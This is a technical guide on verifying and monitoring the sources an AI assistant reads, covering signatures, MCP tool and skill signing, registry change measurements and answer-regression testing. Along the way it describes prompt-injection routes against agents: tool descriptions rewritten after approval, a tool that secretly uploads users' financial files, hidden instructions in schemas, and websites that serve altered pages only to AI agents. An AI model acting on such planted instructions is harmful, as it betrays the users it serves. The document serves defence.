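A page's signature no longer verifies the text once the application converts the page and cuts it into passages. To link each passage to the signed page it came from, the application can store a hash of the passage with the page's name and the version of the conversion software.

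### Old releases with valid signatures

The release number and the expiry date come from The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for distributing software updates securely. Its designers assumed that an attacker might control the download server and considered what that attacker could do without any signing key.

An attacker could replay an old release. Suppose release 41 included a command that deletes existing data, and release 42 removed it. Release 41 still has a genuine signature, so a program that checks only signatures will accept it again. A program that also compares release numbers will detect the older release if it has already accepted release 42, but a new installation has no earlier number to compare against.

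The attacker can also withhold release 42 and keep serving 41. The release number never goes down, so readers' programs can detect the problem only by checking how much time has passed. In TUF, the publisher frequently signs a small *timestamp* file that soon expires. If it lasts 24 hours, an attacker can hide a new release for at most a day before readers' programs raise an error. With the 14-day expiry in the example, the limit is two weeks. The expiry date also protects new installations, because the signed files for a release replaced long ago will have expired.

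A drawback of short expiry dates is that if the vendor's signing job fails on a Friday evening, its customers' programs will start to reject a good guide on Saturday. Readers also can't tell the age of the advice from the timestamp, because a program can renew it every night for a guide that nobody has reread in three years.

The Update Framework (TUF) uses separate keys for separate jobs. The timestamp key has to be on an online server, where it is more likely to be stolen. A thief with only this key could keep presenting an old release as current but could not change a page, because another key signs the list of pages and their hashes. The publisher can keep that key offline and require signatures from, for example, two of three employees. A *root* file lists all the valid keys, so the publisher can replace a stolen one without making every reader set up verification again.

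Another file, the *snapshot*, records which signed lists belong together. This would help with the parcel weights if one team signed the data and another signed the page that gives the unit. Without a snapshot, an attacker could pair last month's file, in kilograms, with this month's page, which gives the unit as pounds, and both signatures would be valid.

### Records of how a document was made

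A signature on a finished document does not show what happened before it was signed. In-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of software production, addresses this. The project's owner signs a *layout*, which lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and how the output of one step must match the input of the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files.

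The steps for the installation guide might be writing it, reviewing it, converting it to web pages and generating the llms.txt file. If someone changes a web page after the conversion, its hash won't match the record and the check fails. The check still passes if a writer types the wrong package name and the reviewer misses it, because every record matches.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements for records of how software was built. The lowest build level requires only that a record exist. The next requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the highest also requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. A separate track covers the source files, and its top level requires a second person to review each change. If a vendor keeps its documentation in a version-controlled repository, that level could help a company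 find out whether one vendor employee can publish an edit alone.

SLSA records may leave out some of what went into a document. Zhu and Wang note that how complete the records are depends on the producer, and that checking each dependency's own records is an additional step. For example, an installation guide can have a flawless record even if one of the packages it recommends has no record at all.

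### How far C2PA and PROV apply to text

C2PA is a standard, from a coalition of technology and media companies, for attaching a signed history to a file. The history can identify the signer, the editing software and the changes made, and a hash links it to the file's contents. The coalition designed the standard mainly for images, video and audio, but it also supports PDF, so a manufacturer could use it for a product manual.

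Plain text is harder to check. Recent versions of the standard describe how to embed a document's history as invisible characters, but a text extractor may discard them, and security filters remove them because attackers use invisible characters to hide instructions. Even if the characters survive, the hash covers the original text and won't match a single passage that a search system has cut out. An application therefore has to check the history before it splits the text, and store the result separately.

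PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a common vocabulary for provenance. It describes things, the activities that produced them, and the people or programs responsible. For example, it could be used to record that a named employee produced the June version of the returns page from a contract during an editing session. PROV works for any kind of text, but it includes no signatures, so a forger can also write a well-formed record. It is therefore more useful for a company's own record of its sources than for checking claims from strangers.

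### Signed tool definitions and renewed consent

A user approves an MCP tool once, but its owner can rewrite the description afterwards. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that the provider sign each tool's full definition, including its name, description, input format and permissions. Any change would then require a new version and a new signature.

The user's application checks the signature, asks for approval, and stores the approved version number with a hash of the definition. It asks again if it later receives a newer version, or the same version number with changed content. If the server presents an older version, the published pseudo-code logs a warning and leaves the decision to allow it to local policy. A company that adopts the scheme should block older versions, or it will be exposed to the replay attack that TUF prevents.

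In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the attacker owned the server that changed its description and would also have owned its signing key, so the altered description would have had a valid signature. Only the renewed request for approval could have protected the user, if the user read it.

The scheme also fails to detect one version of an attack that Bhatt and colleagues use to explain the danger. In this attack, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version but starts searching the user's documents for financial data and uploading them. The signature covers the tool's definition, not the program on the server. The definition can include a hash of the tool's technical interface, but a program can steal files without changing its interface. In that case, the attack would succeed unless something enforced the permissions the user had originally approved.

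Bhatt and colleagues link to a prototype but report no measurements of attacks stopped, delays or users' reactions. The Python package *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security* provides an implementation and is advertised as working with existing servers unchanged. That compatibility makes adoption easier, but those servers have no signatures to check, so the user's application needs a rule for unsigned tools.

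The number of approval requests could also become a problem. If a developer uses 60 tools and each definition changes every two months, that is 360 approvals a year, or about seven a week. Most would be for harmless rewording, and people who approve harmless changes every day are likely to stop reading them.

### A trust schema for skill files

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) starts from this problem of approval by habit. Its schema requires each skill to have a signed manifest that states the skill's version, signer, confidentiality label, permitted actions, and how thoroughly its behaviour has been verified.

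A skill can have one of four levels of verification. If it is *unverified*, a person must approve every action that the system can't undo. If it is *declared*, a trusted signer has read its contents and vouches that it will take only the listed actions, so the system approves those automatically. A *tested* skill has also passed hostile tests, and a *formal* skill has a mathematical proof of its limits, a level Metere describes as an aspiration for now.

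Before a session starts, the system checks the manifest's format, the signer, the signature, the confidentiality limits of the signer and user, and whether the signer has the authority to grant the stated level. It then registers the permitted actions. A failure at any point stops the skill from loading. The system rejects an old manifest if it has already seen a newer one, but this doesn't protect a new installation. During the session, the agent can't change its own skills without human approval, and the system must verify a changed skill again before the next session.

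The schema usefully separates who signed a skill from what anyone knows about its behaviour. Metere argues that trusting a skill because it is signed is like assuming that a signed program can't be malware. But a high level also removes protection. Suppose a tested skill may make payments and reads a supplier's web page to find the account number. If someone edits that page, the skill's signature remains valid and the payment is still a permitted action, so nobody is asked to approve it. The permission would have to name the recipient to prevent this.

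Metere based the schema on his own open-source system, enclawed. He sketches how to test a verification method against groups of hostile models, but the sketch does not show how often the levels would be right.

### Approving a skill together with its dependencies

Zhu and Wang's program, ClosureBound, computes one hash for a skill and everything it relies on, including what a signature on the skill's folder doesn't cover. In their example, a user authorises one payment through a skill that relies on version 2.1 of a bank-transfer helper. The helper then updates itself to 2.2, which sends the money to a different recipient. The skill's own files and signature haven't changed, but the combined hash has, so the old approval no longer applies.

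Researchers prepared 40 test cases, 32 of them unsafe. A program that checked only the main skill's identity allowed 26 of the unsafe ones. Checking all the dependencies when the skill loaded reduced this to 20, and also checking the intended action during preparation reduced it to eight. The full program repeated the checks at the moment of the action and allowed none. It also gave the right answer in the eight harmless cases, which included a dependency update with a new approval.

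Zhu and Wang wrote the test cases themselves to exercise particular checks, so removing a check was bound to let some through, and these counts should not be read as detection rates. Their test program also used simple markers in place of real signatures, and they have not released its code. The checks took about a tenth of a millisecond, excluding the time needed to fetch and verify dependencies over a network, which would probably be far longer.

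Their survey of 549 public skills is better evidence that the gap exists. In 67 of them, the instructions linked to files in the same repository but outside the skill's own folder. A publisher who signed only the folder would leave those files unprotected.

### What MCP and its registries have adopted

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, March 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, reported that the protocol had no mandatory cryptographic check of a server's identity or content. Applications trusted a server based on its web address or its location on the local disk.

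Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which describes the July 2026 release, still lists no requirement to sign or hash tool definitions. Servers should now identify themselves in each response, but a dishonest server can give a false name. Two changes make it easier for an application to compute its own hashes. The list of tools no longer varies between connections, and servers should return it in a consistent order, so reordering is less likely to cause a false alarm.

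Zhu and Wang warn that an application should not rely on an old approval just because its copy of the list has not expired, since the service can change before the copy expires.

SEP-1766, a proposal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), would require servers to publish a hash for every tool, according to *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from MCP Hangar, a company that sells controls for MCP. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026. By late 2026 it was not on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, and no title on that list mentioned signing or hashing tool definitions.

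*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) is a more ambitious proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's standards. It would add signatures to tool definitions and individual messages, and protect against replay. Sharif published a revised version in August, but it remains an individual's draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

Skill files gained a standard delivery method on 13 September 2026, when the Model Context Protocol's Skills extension became final. According to Arcade's *Skills over MCP explained*, a company blog post about the draft, the extension lets a server deliver its own skills over the connection that already carries its tools. A hash from that same server would reveal a damaged download but not deception by the server's operator. The extension is optional, and the group responsible for it can't dictate how applications behave. The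 documentation for mcp-use, a toolkit that implemented the draft, recommends that applications ask the user before activating a skill.

The official MCP Registry, a public directory of servers, checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in the server's name, which makes it harder to impersonate a known company. This check does not keep the tool descriptions from changing, because the application gets them later from the server itself. With a remote server, the user often can't check the running code either.

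### When a valid signature covers a bad edit

A signature does not show why a page was edited. If an employee of an appliance maker changes the wrong returns page and the website signs every page automatically, the mistaken page gets a valid signature. The same happens if a criminal logs in with the employee's password and edits the page, or if a manager orders staff to publish something false.

How a publisher signs its pages matters more than whether it signs them. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 bad edits to suppliers' pages, 70 are staff mistakes, 20 are made with stolen passwords, and 10 come from attackers who have taken over a domain or a delivery network. If the website's editing system signed pages automatically, signatures would expose only the last 10. If an employee had to approve each page with a separate hardware key, signatures could also expose the 20 edits made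 with stolen passwords. Neither method would expose the 70 staff mistakes. A company can ask its important suppliers which kind of signing they use.

Signatures narrow down the causes of a suspicious change. An invalid signature on a page that used to have a valid one points to tampering or a technical fault. A valid signature does not show whether 14 days is correct, so the shop should next ask the supplier whether the edit was intended.

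### When nothing is signed

Most web pages have no signature on their text, and a shop can't make 2,000 suppliers add one. The shop can instead record the first version it sees and require a review of any later change. Remote-login software has long used a similar method, storing a server's key at the first connection and warning the user if the key later changes.

The shop saves the extracted text of the returns page with its hash, the page's address and the time. An employee compares the terms with the supply contract and marks the version as approved. At each later visit, a program recomputes the hash. If the hash matches the saved one, the approval stands. Otherwise, the employee sees the old and new text side by side.

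Comparing a document with its first version cannot detect harmful text that was there from the start. The guides in the Context Hub test contained such text, and an application that accepted them automatically would have compared later versions against it. For this reason, MCP Hangar requires an administrator to approve each hash instead of approving the first version automatically. For an important page, the reviewer can also compare the first copy with one from a few months earlier in a public web archive, which would reveal a recent change.

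The time needed to review differences is predictable. If each of the shop's 2,000 pages changes twice a year, there are 4,000 reviews, or 16 per working day. At three minutes each, they take 48 minutes a day.

Some changes can take effect before anyone reviews them. The shop can use a new version of the returns page immediately and review it the same day, but the agents should keep using the approved copy of the installation guide until a person accepts the new version.

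#### What to include in the hash

For MCP tools, the hash should cover the whole definition, because a hash can't detect a change in text it leaves out. A tool's input format can contain explanatory text that the model reads but the approval window may not show, and Shen and colleagues point out that an attacker can put instructions there. In a small experiment in *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, jkelly-dev1 found that a hash of only what the approval window displayed detected one of eight test changes. One developer chose those eight changes, so they can't establish a general detection rate.

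*ADR 011 Tool Signing*, a design note from the open-source project Assay, describes separate hashes for a tool's description and its input format, so a reviewer can see which part has changed. Assay also planned to add signatures, but listed transparency log checks as pending.

### What official guidance covers

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the joint guidance *AI Data Security*. Its subtitle refers to data used to "train and operate" AI systems, but some of its advice does not cover both uses.

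The advice on provenance is for organisations to prefer authoritative sources, record where data came from and how it moved through the system, and keep that record in a signed, append-only form. A shop can apply this to its suppliers' pages. The advice to use hashes to detect changes in storage or transmission also applies to stored copies of documents, but a hash will not detect an edit that the supplier made before the shop first fetched the page.

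The advice on signatures covers only datasets used for training, fine-tuning and other processes that change a model's parameters. The agencies want the original data signed, and each later revision signed by the person who made it. The detailed warnings about web data, including the one about split-view poisoning through expired domains, also come from research on training datasets. The same weaknesses affect pages that an agent reads at run time, but the guidance includes no procedure for verifying such a page before a model uses it.

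NIST's 2025 report on attacks against AI systems discusses documents that an attacker changes at run time, but its recommendation to publish and check hashes concerns training data. A company that builds its assistant on another firm's model and trains nothing itself could therefore follow this recommendation without checking any of the documents its assistant reads.

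## Watching sources for changes

The effort needed to keep comparing the shop's 2,000 pages with their approved text depends on how often the pages change. The best recent measurements are of MCP servers, because a public registry lists them and keeps a history of their entries.

### How often registry entries change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined every entry in the official MCP Registry in August 2026. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared consecutive versions of those 8,900 and found that 51.1% of the servers had changed their description, the software packages they install, or the web address where they run. The changed servers are about 21% of the whole registry. This is a minimum, because servers with only one version could not be compared.

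Kraishan calls a change "silent" if the identifiers stay the same while their meaning or destination changes. Of the 8,900 servers, 40.6% had at least one such change. The term is broader than *silent edit*, because these changes came with a new version number. Any rewritten description counts, and about nine-tenths of the servers in the 40.6% had one, though many of the rewrites may only have corrected a typing error.

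The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same registry name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but a takeover would look the same in the registry, and MCP has no way to notify people who have already installed the server.

The second study, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), covers a shorter period in more detail. It uses 120 saved copies of the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, when the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. Bharti hashed each server's whole entry and, separately, its description, which the registry limits to 100 characters. On average, 11.9% of the entries present at the start of a 30-day period changed in at least one field during that period, and 3.3% changed their description. Bharti sells a scanner for MCP servers, but has released the data and code behind these figures.

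The percentages have different denominators:

| Study | Share that changed | What counts as a change | Out of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 51.1% | Description, packages or remote address | 8,900 servers with several versions | Up to 11 months |
| Kraishan | 21.0% | Description, packages or remote address | All 21,643 servers | Up to 11 months |
| Bharti | 24.8% | Any field in the entry | 18,748 servers compared at least ten times | Up to 89 days |
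| Bharti | 11.9% | Any field in the entry | Servers present at the start | 30 days |
| Bharti | 3.3% | Description only | Servers present at the start | 30 days |

Neither study covered live tool descriptions, because the registry doesn't store them. If a server's owner rewrote a tool description after approval, as in Invariant Labs' demonstration, the server would still count as unchanged in both studies.

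### Why a daily rate gives the wrong monthly share

On a typical day in Bharti's data, 1.47% of entries changed. Over 30 days, 11.9% changed, about a third of the 35.8% expected if every entry had a 1.47% chance of changing each day.

The calculation assumes that every entry is equally likely to change. Suppose a registry has 100 servers, and one of them changes every day while the other 99 never do. The daily rate is 1%, and compounding it predicts that 26% of the servers will have changed after 30 days, but only 1% will have. The real registry was less extreme, but the 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes, and three-quarters of the servers had none.

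Using the measured share to plan reviews leads to the opposite error, underestimating the workload. That share counts a server once even if it changes ten times, and it leaves out servers that join during the month. Bharti made this mistake in the first version of the paper, estimating that about 20 descriptions a day would need another check. A direct count for the last 30 days gave an average of 38.7 a day. A team estimating its workload should therefore count individual changes rather than the number of sources that changed.

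### Ordinary web pages

The best-known measurements of how often ordinary web pages change are more than twenty years old. Around 2000, Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina reported that about 40% of the 720,000 pages they had fetched daily for four months changed within a week. They compared a checksum of the whole file, so a new advert or visitor counter registered as a change. In 2003, Dennis Fetterly and colleagues published a study of about 151 million pages, downloaded weekly for 11 weeks. They also compared the words on each page, and found that most changes affected only the formatting code or were otherwise trivial.

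These rates probably don't hold for a returns policy in 2026, but they suggest that a monitor which hashes whole web pages will raise far more alarms than anyone can review, most of which won't matter. For current supplier pages and installation guides, a team's own logs are a better source. A month of daily copies is enough for a first estimate of the workload, but not to estimate how often rare changes occur on any single page.

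### The monitoring procedure

The following steps turn a fetched page into a decision by a person.

1. **Fetch the page as the application does.** The monitor uses the same address, network location and text extraction as the assistant, and identifies itself to the website in the same way. It is better still to hash the text that the assistant itself received, which removes any doubt about whether the two match.
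2. **Strip irrelevant formatting.** This includes repeated spaces, today's date in a page header and the list of recently viewed products. The monitor should keep numbers, units, link addresses and anything inside a command. It should also keep the spaces at the start of a line of code, because in Python and some configuration files they change what the code does.
3. **Hash the remaining text and compare it** with the hash of the approved version.
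4. **Show the difference**, with a few lines of context.
5. **Sort by consequence**, so that the reviewer sees the changes that could do the most damage first.
6. **Review.** A person accepts the new text, rejects it, or asks the supplier about it. The system records the decision with the name, time and both versions.

The monitor should also flag failed fetches. Otherwise, it might record an empty page, an error message or a login form as the new text of the returns policy, or skip the page for weeks without alerting anyone. Sources that disappear usually come back. Bharti recorded 778 cases of a server disappearing from the registry and returning, 12 of them with a different description. The monitor should compare a returning source with the last approved text rather than treat it as new.

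#### Whitespace and other false alarms

Bharti's own scanner shows how easily the second step goes wrong. It evaluates each server's description once and stores a hash of the text it evaluated. Bharti compared 18,543 of these records with the registry, and 781 seemed to refer to a description that the registry no longer published. Of these, 34 were false alarms, because the scanner had removed surrounding whitespace before computing the hash and the comparison program had not.

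False alarms in 4% of cases are tolerable, but they can also occur for every source at once. Suppose the shop updates its text extraction software, and the new version puts line breaks in different places. All 2,000 hashes change, and reviewing the pages at three minutes each takes 100 hours. To prevent this, the shop can keep the original files of its approved pages, run the new software on them, and compute new hashes before it resumes monitoring.

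Reviewers also need to see all the text the model receives. A comparison that shows only the visible words misses a changed link address or an invisible character. The same applies to text from tools. Island's *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English* reports that 0.8% of MCP servers return output with control codes that can mislead a person, for example by hiding text or rewriting links in a terminal window. Island sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this figure. Whatever the exact figure, the review screen should show such codes as visible symbols and never execute them.

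#### Which changes to review first

The size of an edit does not reliably show its importance. A supplier's website redesign may change hundreds of pages without altering any terms, while changing a term from 30 days to 14 affects only two digits. In Bharti's data, the tool count stated in one server's description went from 8 to 27 in a single day, also an edit of a few characters.

The scores from the source inventory set the initial order of changes, so a change to the installation guide comes before one to the returns page. A program can then move up any change that affects a number, price, command, package name, web address, or word such as "not" or "unless". Removed warnings also belong near the top.

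Many changes come in groups. The ten busiest publishers made 17.7% of the changes in Bharti's data. If a supplier replaces its telephone number on 80 pages, the reviewer can confirm the new number once and accept all 80 changes, as long as the program has checked that nothing else on those pages changed.

Frequent change may also be a mild warning sign. Kraishan scanned the servers' source code for weaknesses, and servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. But Kraishan did not adjust for code size, and larger programs had more findings and may well publish more versions too. The scanner was wrong in 44% of the findings that Kraishan checked by hand. A team could use this association to break ties in the queue, but for little else.

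webhosting.today recommends an alert on every change to an llms.txt file, because the file should rarely change. But some files will trigger regular alerts because they come from plugins that help websites rank in search engines, and a plugin update can rewrite the file. Such plugins produced 28 of the 110 files that webhosting.today found. For these files, an alert about a line inserted by an attacker would be mixed in with alerts about routine changes.

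A program can compare versions of the largest file, which has 727 KB of text. The article also argues that nobody would do this, but that is true only of comparison by hand. If one paragraph is added to a long file, the program shows only that paragraph as changed. Length becomes a problem only if the plugin also reorders the rest of the file.

### Checks for data feeds

Comparing each new file with the previous one can reveal unusual changes in a feed that the publisher updates every day. A hash is of little use here, because every new file has a different one. For the feed of parcel weights, which might have 50,000 rows, four kinds of check cover most faults.

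| Check | What the program compares | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Column names, order and types with those of the last accepted file | A renamed column, or text where there should be a number |
| Units | The documentation page with its approved text, and some feed weights with parcels the shop has weighed | A switch from kilograms to pounds |
| Row count | Today's number of rows with yesterday's | A download that stopped after 31,000 rows |
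| Value ranges | Each product's weight with its previous weight, as well as with fixed limits | A weight of 0, or a sudden jump for one product |

Comparing each product's weight with its own earlier value catches the switch from kilograms to pounds, which a fixed limit would miss. Products rarely change weight, so the ratio of new to old is exactly 1 for nearly every product on a normal day. After the switch, nearly every ratio is about 2.2. If the program blocks the whole file when it detects this pattern, it also keeps out wrong weights for new products, which have no earlier value to compare.

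If one supplier switches the weights of its 500 products from kilograms to pounds, the average over all 50,000 rows rises by little more than 1%. The program should also count the products whose weight changed by more than, say, 20%, and list them by supplier. In this case it would count 500 products instead of the usual five.

An attacker can change a single row without failing any check on totals. The loss would be small if the row held a parcel weight, but it could be very large if the row held a supplier's bank account number. A feed of account numbers therefore needs a row-by-row comparison and a person's approval for each changed account.

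The shop can choose its limits by running the checks on the last 90 days of files and counting the alarms. If a limit would have raised an alarm every other day, employees would soon stop reading the alarms. A feed can also fail by staying the same. If the publisher normally sends new data each morning, identical files two days in a row suggest that something upstream has stopped.

### Rechecking the sources that changed most

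Some checks, such as a careful reading by a person or a security scan with a language model, are too expensive to run on every source every day, so a team might repeat them only for the sources that have changed most in the past. Bharti tested this policy on the registry by ranking servers by their changes in the first 44 or 60 days, choosing the top 5%, and looking at what changed afterwards.

In a ranking of servers by past changes, the top 5% included only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed. Counting new servers, which can't appear in such a ranking, lowered the share to about 10%.

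Past changes help predict later ones. In a related comparison, 13.8% of servers that had changed their description before changed it again, while 2.8% of the others changed theirs. But only about 50 out of 1,000 servers had changed their description before. At these rates, about 7 of the 50 would change again, and about 27 of the other 950 would change for the first time. Rechecking the 50 would therefore find 7 of the 34 changes, or about a fifth. A budget for rechecking more servers wouldn't make the ranking much more useful, because the other 950 have no past changes to rank them by.

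The policy can also look better than it is. For changes in any field, the top 5% of servers accounted for 47% of all later changes but only 13% to 17% of the servers that changed. A manager who sees the first figure may think the team covers half the problem, when it is mostly rechecking the same few busy servers.

#### A hash trigger and a full sweep

Bharti recommends two controls instead. The first is to repeat the resource-intensive check whenever a description's hash changes. Computing a hash takes almost no computation, so every source can be watched. The second is to recheck every source at a fixed interval, whether or not its hash has changed. For a registry of about 19,000 servers, the hash trigger produces about 39 rechecks a day. Rechecking every source weekly adds about 2,700 a day, and doing so monthly adds about 630.

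The sweep finds new sources that nobody had added to the monitor, and it limits the damage when the monitor fails. After removing the 34 false alarms, Bharti had 747 stored judgements about text that was no longer in the registry. In 379 of them, the text was already out of date when the scanner judged it, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. The scanner now rejects copies more than 24 hours old. Bharti has not released the scanner's records, so nobody else can check these counts. However, any monitor that reads from a stored copy could fail in the same way.

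Only 13 of the 747 outdated judgements had passed their expiry dates, so they cannot replace the hash trigger. Expiry dates are still needed for pages that go out of date without an edit.

To check all 2,000 pages every month, someone at the shop would have to read 67 pages a day, which would take more than three hours at three minutes each. It makes more sense to have a program fetch every page again in full, extract the text from scratch, compare it with the approved version, and check who owns the domains and packages that the page mentions. A person then needs to reread only the pages with the highest scores.

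### Sizing the work for the shop

Bharti's direct count works out to 2.04 changed descriptions per 1,000 entries per day. At that rate, the shop's 2,000 pages would need about four reviews a day, including weekends, or about six per working day. At three minutes each, the reviews would take less than 20 minutes per working day.

The rate comes from registry descriptions of at most 100 characters, and a supplier's page has far more text that could change. The earlier assumption of two changes per page a year gave 16 reviews per working day. One person could handle either load, but the difference matters when planning cover for holidays and sick leave, because two weeks without a reviewer would leave 60 to 160 changes in the queue.

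The next decision is how often to check. Suppose the assistant reads the returns page live, a separate program checks the page once a day, and an employee takes half a day to review an alarm. If a bad edit is made at a random hour, the program detects it after 12 hours on average, and the review takes another 12. The edit is therefore active for one day on average and reaches 200 customers.

| Time between checks | Average time a lasting bad edit is active | Wrong answers | Chance that a check sees a six-hour edit |
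|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 200 | 25% |
| 6 hours | 15 hours | 125 | 100% |
| 1 hour | 12.5 hours | 104 | 100% |

Checking sources every six hours instead of daily prevents 75 wrong answers. Checking hourly prevents only 21 more, because most of the remaining delay comes from the review. Having someone look at the most serious alarms within two hours would help more. With six-hourly checks, that would reduce the total number of wrong answers to about 42.

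A bad edit that the supplier corrects after six hours reaches 50 customers. The daily check misses it three times out of four, and the shop may never learn why those customers got a different answer. Even when the check catches the edit, the supplier has usually corrected it before the review ends. The alarm then prevents few wrong answers, but the shop can use it to identify which customers to contact.

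The shop can do better by hashing the text each time the assistant reads the page. With 200 uses a day, the application would detect an edit within about seven minutes, without extra fetches. Detection is slower for a page that the assistant reads twice a month, but the alarm still comes with the first answer the edit affects. If the assistant answers from an index, the application should compare hashes during the nightly refresh, so that the alarm goes off when the new text enters the index. A lasting bad edit would then affect answers only during the half-day review, and would reach 100 customers.

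Frequent separate sweeps to check for changes can annoy website owners. An hourly sweep of 2,000 pages makes 48,000 requests a day, and some sites will block a program that sends too many. HTTP lets a program request a page only if it has changed, which saves traffic, but the program then depends on the server to report changes correctly. The sweep should therefore download every page each time.

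New sources may need closer attention at first. In a group of MCP servers that Bharti followed from their first week to their tenth, description changes fell from 3.6 to 0.7 per 1,000 server-days. Kraishan also found that at least half of the servers that had changed did so for the first time on the day they were published. Authors presumably correct their first mistakes quickly. This applies to newly written documents, not to a ten-year-old page that the shop has just started using.

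The half-day for reviews is an assumption, but the shop can measure the actual delay. Once a month, someone changes a digit in the saved copy of an approved page without telling the reviewer, and the next check should report a difference. If nobody has asked about it two days later, the actual delay is much longer than half a day.

### Pages that show AI systems different text

A monitor can miss a change if the website sends it a different page from the one it sends to the AI application. When a program requests a web page, it normally sends a short description of itself, the *user agent*, which the website can use to decide what to send back. According to webhosting.today, the security company SPLX showed in October 2025 that a one-line check of the user agent was enough to send an invented page only to the systems behind ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity. Both presented its contents as fact.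 In another SPLX test, a false CV sent only to AI systems changed the result of an AI-assisted hiring decision.

Shaked Zychlinski of the software company JFrog described a more elaborate version in August 2025. In his design, a website detects AI agents by their technical characteristics and serves them a page that looks the same as the normal one but contains hidden instructions.

A monitor that identifies itself as a monitor or an ordinary browser would receive the clean page in both cases. Its hash would match every day while the assistant read something else. Hashing the text that the assistant received solves most of this problem. This is harder when the model's provider fetches the page from its own servers, because the shop can't send requests from them. If the provider doesn't return the text it fetched, the shop can fetch important pages itself and pass the text to the model.

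Comparing today's text with yesterday's still won't reveal a website that has treated AI systems differently since the first visit. To detect this, the shop can repeat the comparison of two copies fetched within the same minute, using the text the assistant received as one of them. Cookie notices and similar content also produce differences, so this check is more practical as part of the monthly sweep than every day.

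### Sources that were bad from the start

Change monitoring relies on the approved text being good. Between July and October 2026, Ox Security, which sells software supply-chain security, examined 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox found that 82% "were malicious in their first observed version", so there was no clean version to compare them with.

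The 82% probably covers the MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious, since it follows two figures about MCP servers in the article, but the article does not say this outright. It can't refer to all half a million components. The true share of servers that were harmful from the start may be lower, because the figure depends on when each server was "first observed". If Ox began watching in July, a server whose owner had made it harmful in June would count as harmful from the start. But even if the true share were half, a monitor that checks only for changes would miss a large part of the problem.

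The article also reports hidden instructions or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the flagged MCP servers. Kraishan's scanner found no poisoned tool descriptions in the registry. The results are compatible because Ox's percentage covers only servers it had already flagged, and the article doesn't give their number.

Kraishan's zero result is also less reassuring than it looks. The scanner searched for known kinds of wording, so it could miss a disguised instruction. Kraishan puts the upper limit at 0.03% of 14,353 servers, but the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories. Using 4,238 as the denominator raises the limit to about 0.09%.

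Two-thirds of the MCP servers in Ox's figures ran on the publisher's own computers. A hash of a tool's description won't reveal changes to the program on those computers, so detecting such changes requires testing how the tool behaves.

The first approval of a source therefore deserves more time than the three minutes for a later change. The reviewer has to read the whole text, follow its links, and check the packages and domains it names. If the shop adds ten sources a week and spends 20 minutes on each, first approvals take a little over three hours a week, which may well be more than it spends on changes to the other 2,000. An address that appears in the logs for the first time should go into the same review queue, even though the monitor has no earlier text to compare it with.

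## Testing whether a change has altered the system's behaviour

Comparing old and new text does not show which of the system's answers have changed. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, had a question-answering system search one part of a large collection of web pages, then seven parts. On average, only 1.2 of the eight documents it retrieved for a question were the same as before, and for 28% of the questions all eight were new. Even so, the old and new answers had the same meaning in about 79% of comparisons.

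Answers can also change when a page's text stays the same. Another page can push it out of the search results, new extraction software can split it in a different place, the provider can alter the model, or a tool's owner can change its code without changing its description. To find such changes, the team has to test the answers directly.

### The paired test

The shop takes a snapshot of its index before and after a change and runs the same test questions on both. It keeps the model version, prompt, search settings and number of passages fixed. It runs each question at least twice per snapshot to allow for random variation in the answers. The runs should alternate between the snapshots, so that a fault at the model's provider affects both. The shop should keep every answer, including "I don't know", because rerunning only the disappointing ones would make the system look steadier than it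 is.

In Ning and Li's main test, of 400 real search queries, 21.1% of answers from different snapshots disagreed in meaning. But 10.9% disagreed even when both came from the same snapshot. Only the difference, about 10 percentage points, is evidence that the documents had an effect:

effect of the change = disagreement between snapshots − disagreement within a snapshot

Ning and Li had a language model judge whether two answers meant the same, without telling it which snapshot each came from. They also compared the wording, which differed in about 75% of cases when nothing had changed and in 81% between snapshots, an increase of 6.4 points.

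In 800 comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the reference answer and 34 began to match it, so accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to a different one, which doesn't affect accuracy. On 40 of the 400 questions, the two old answers agreed with each other and so did the two new ones, but the new answers differed from the old. A customer who asked one of those questions before and after the change would probably have noticed the difference.

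The 10 points are not a general rate, because Ning and Li added documents instead of editing them, used models from only one company, and found an effect on meaning of 2.1 points with a second set of 200 trivia questions.

Coding agents are harder to test in this way, because one different step can lead to different pages and tools. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program that records an agent's run and replays chosen parts of it while the rest runs live. A team could replay a recorded installation up to the point where the agent opens the guide, supply the new text, and let the agent continue in a sandbox. The comparison should cover the agent's actions, such as the packages it installed and the addresses it contacted, as well as its reply. Chawla and Koul tested the program on six recorded failures with simulated models, so it still needs a trial with real ones.

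### Deciding which answer is right

If the answer changes from 30 days to 14, the paired test shows the change but not which figure is correct. The expected answer therefore has to come from a source other than the supplier's page, in this case the supply contract. If the shop copied its expected answers from the page, it would also copy any mistakes on it. When the terms do change, the test fails until someone confirms the new period with the supplier and updates the expected answer.

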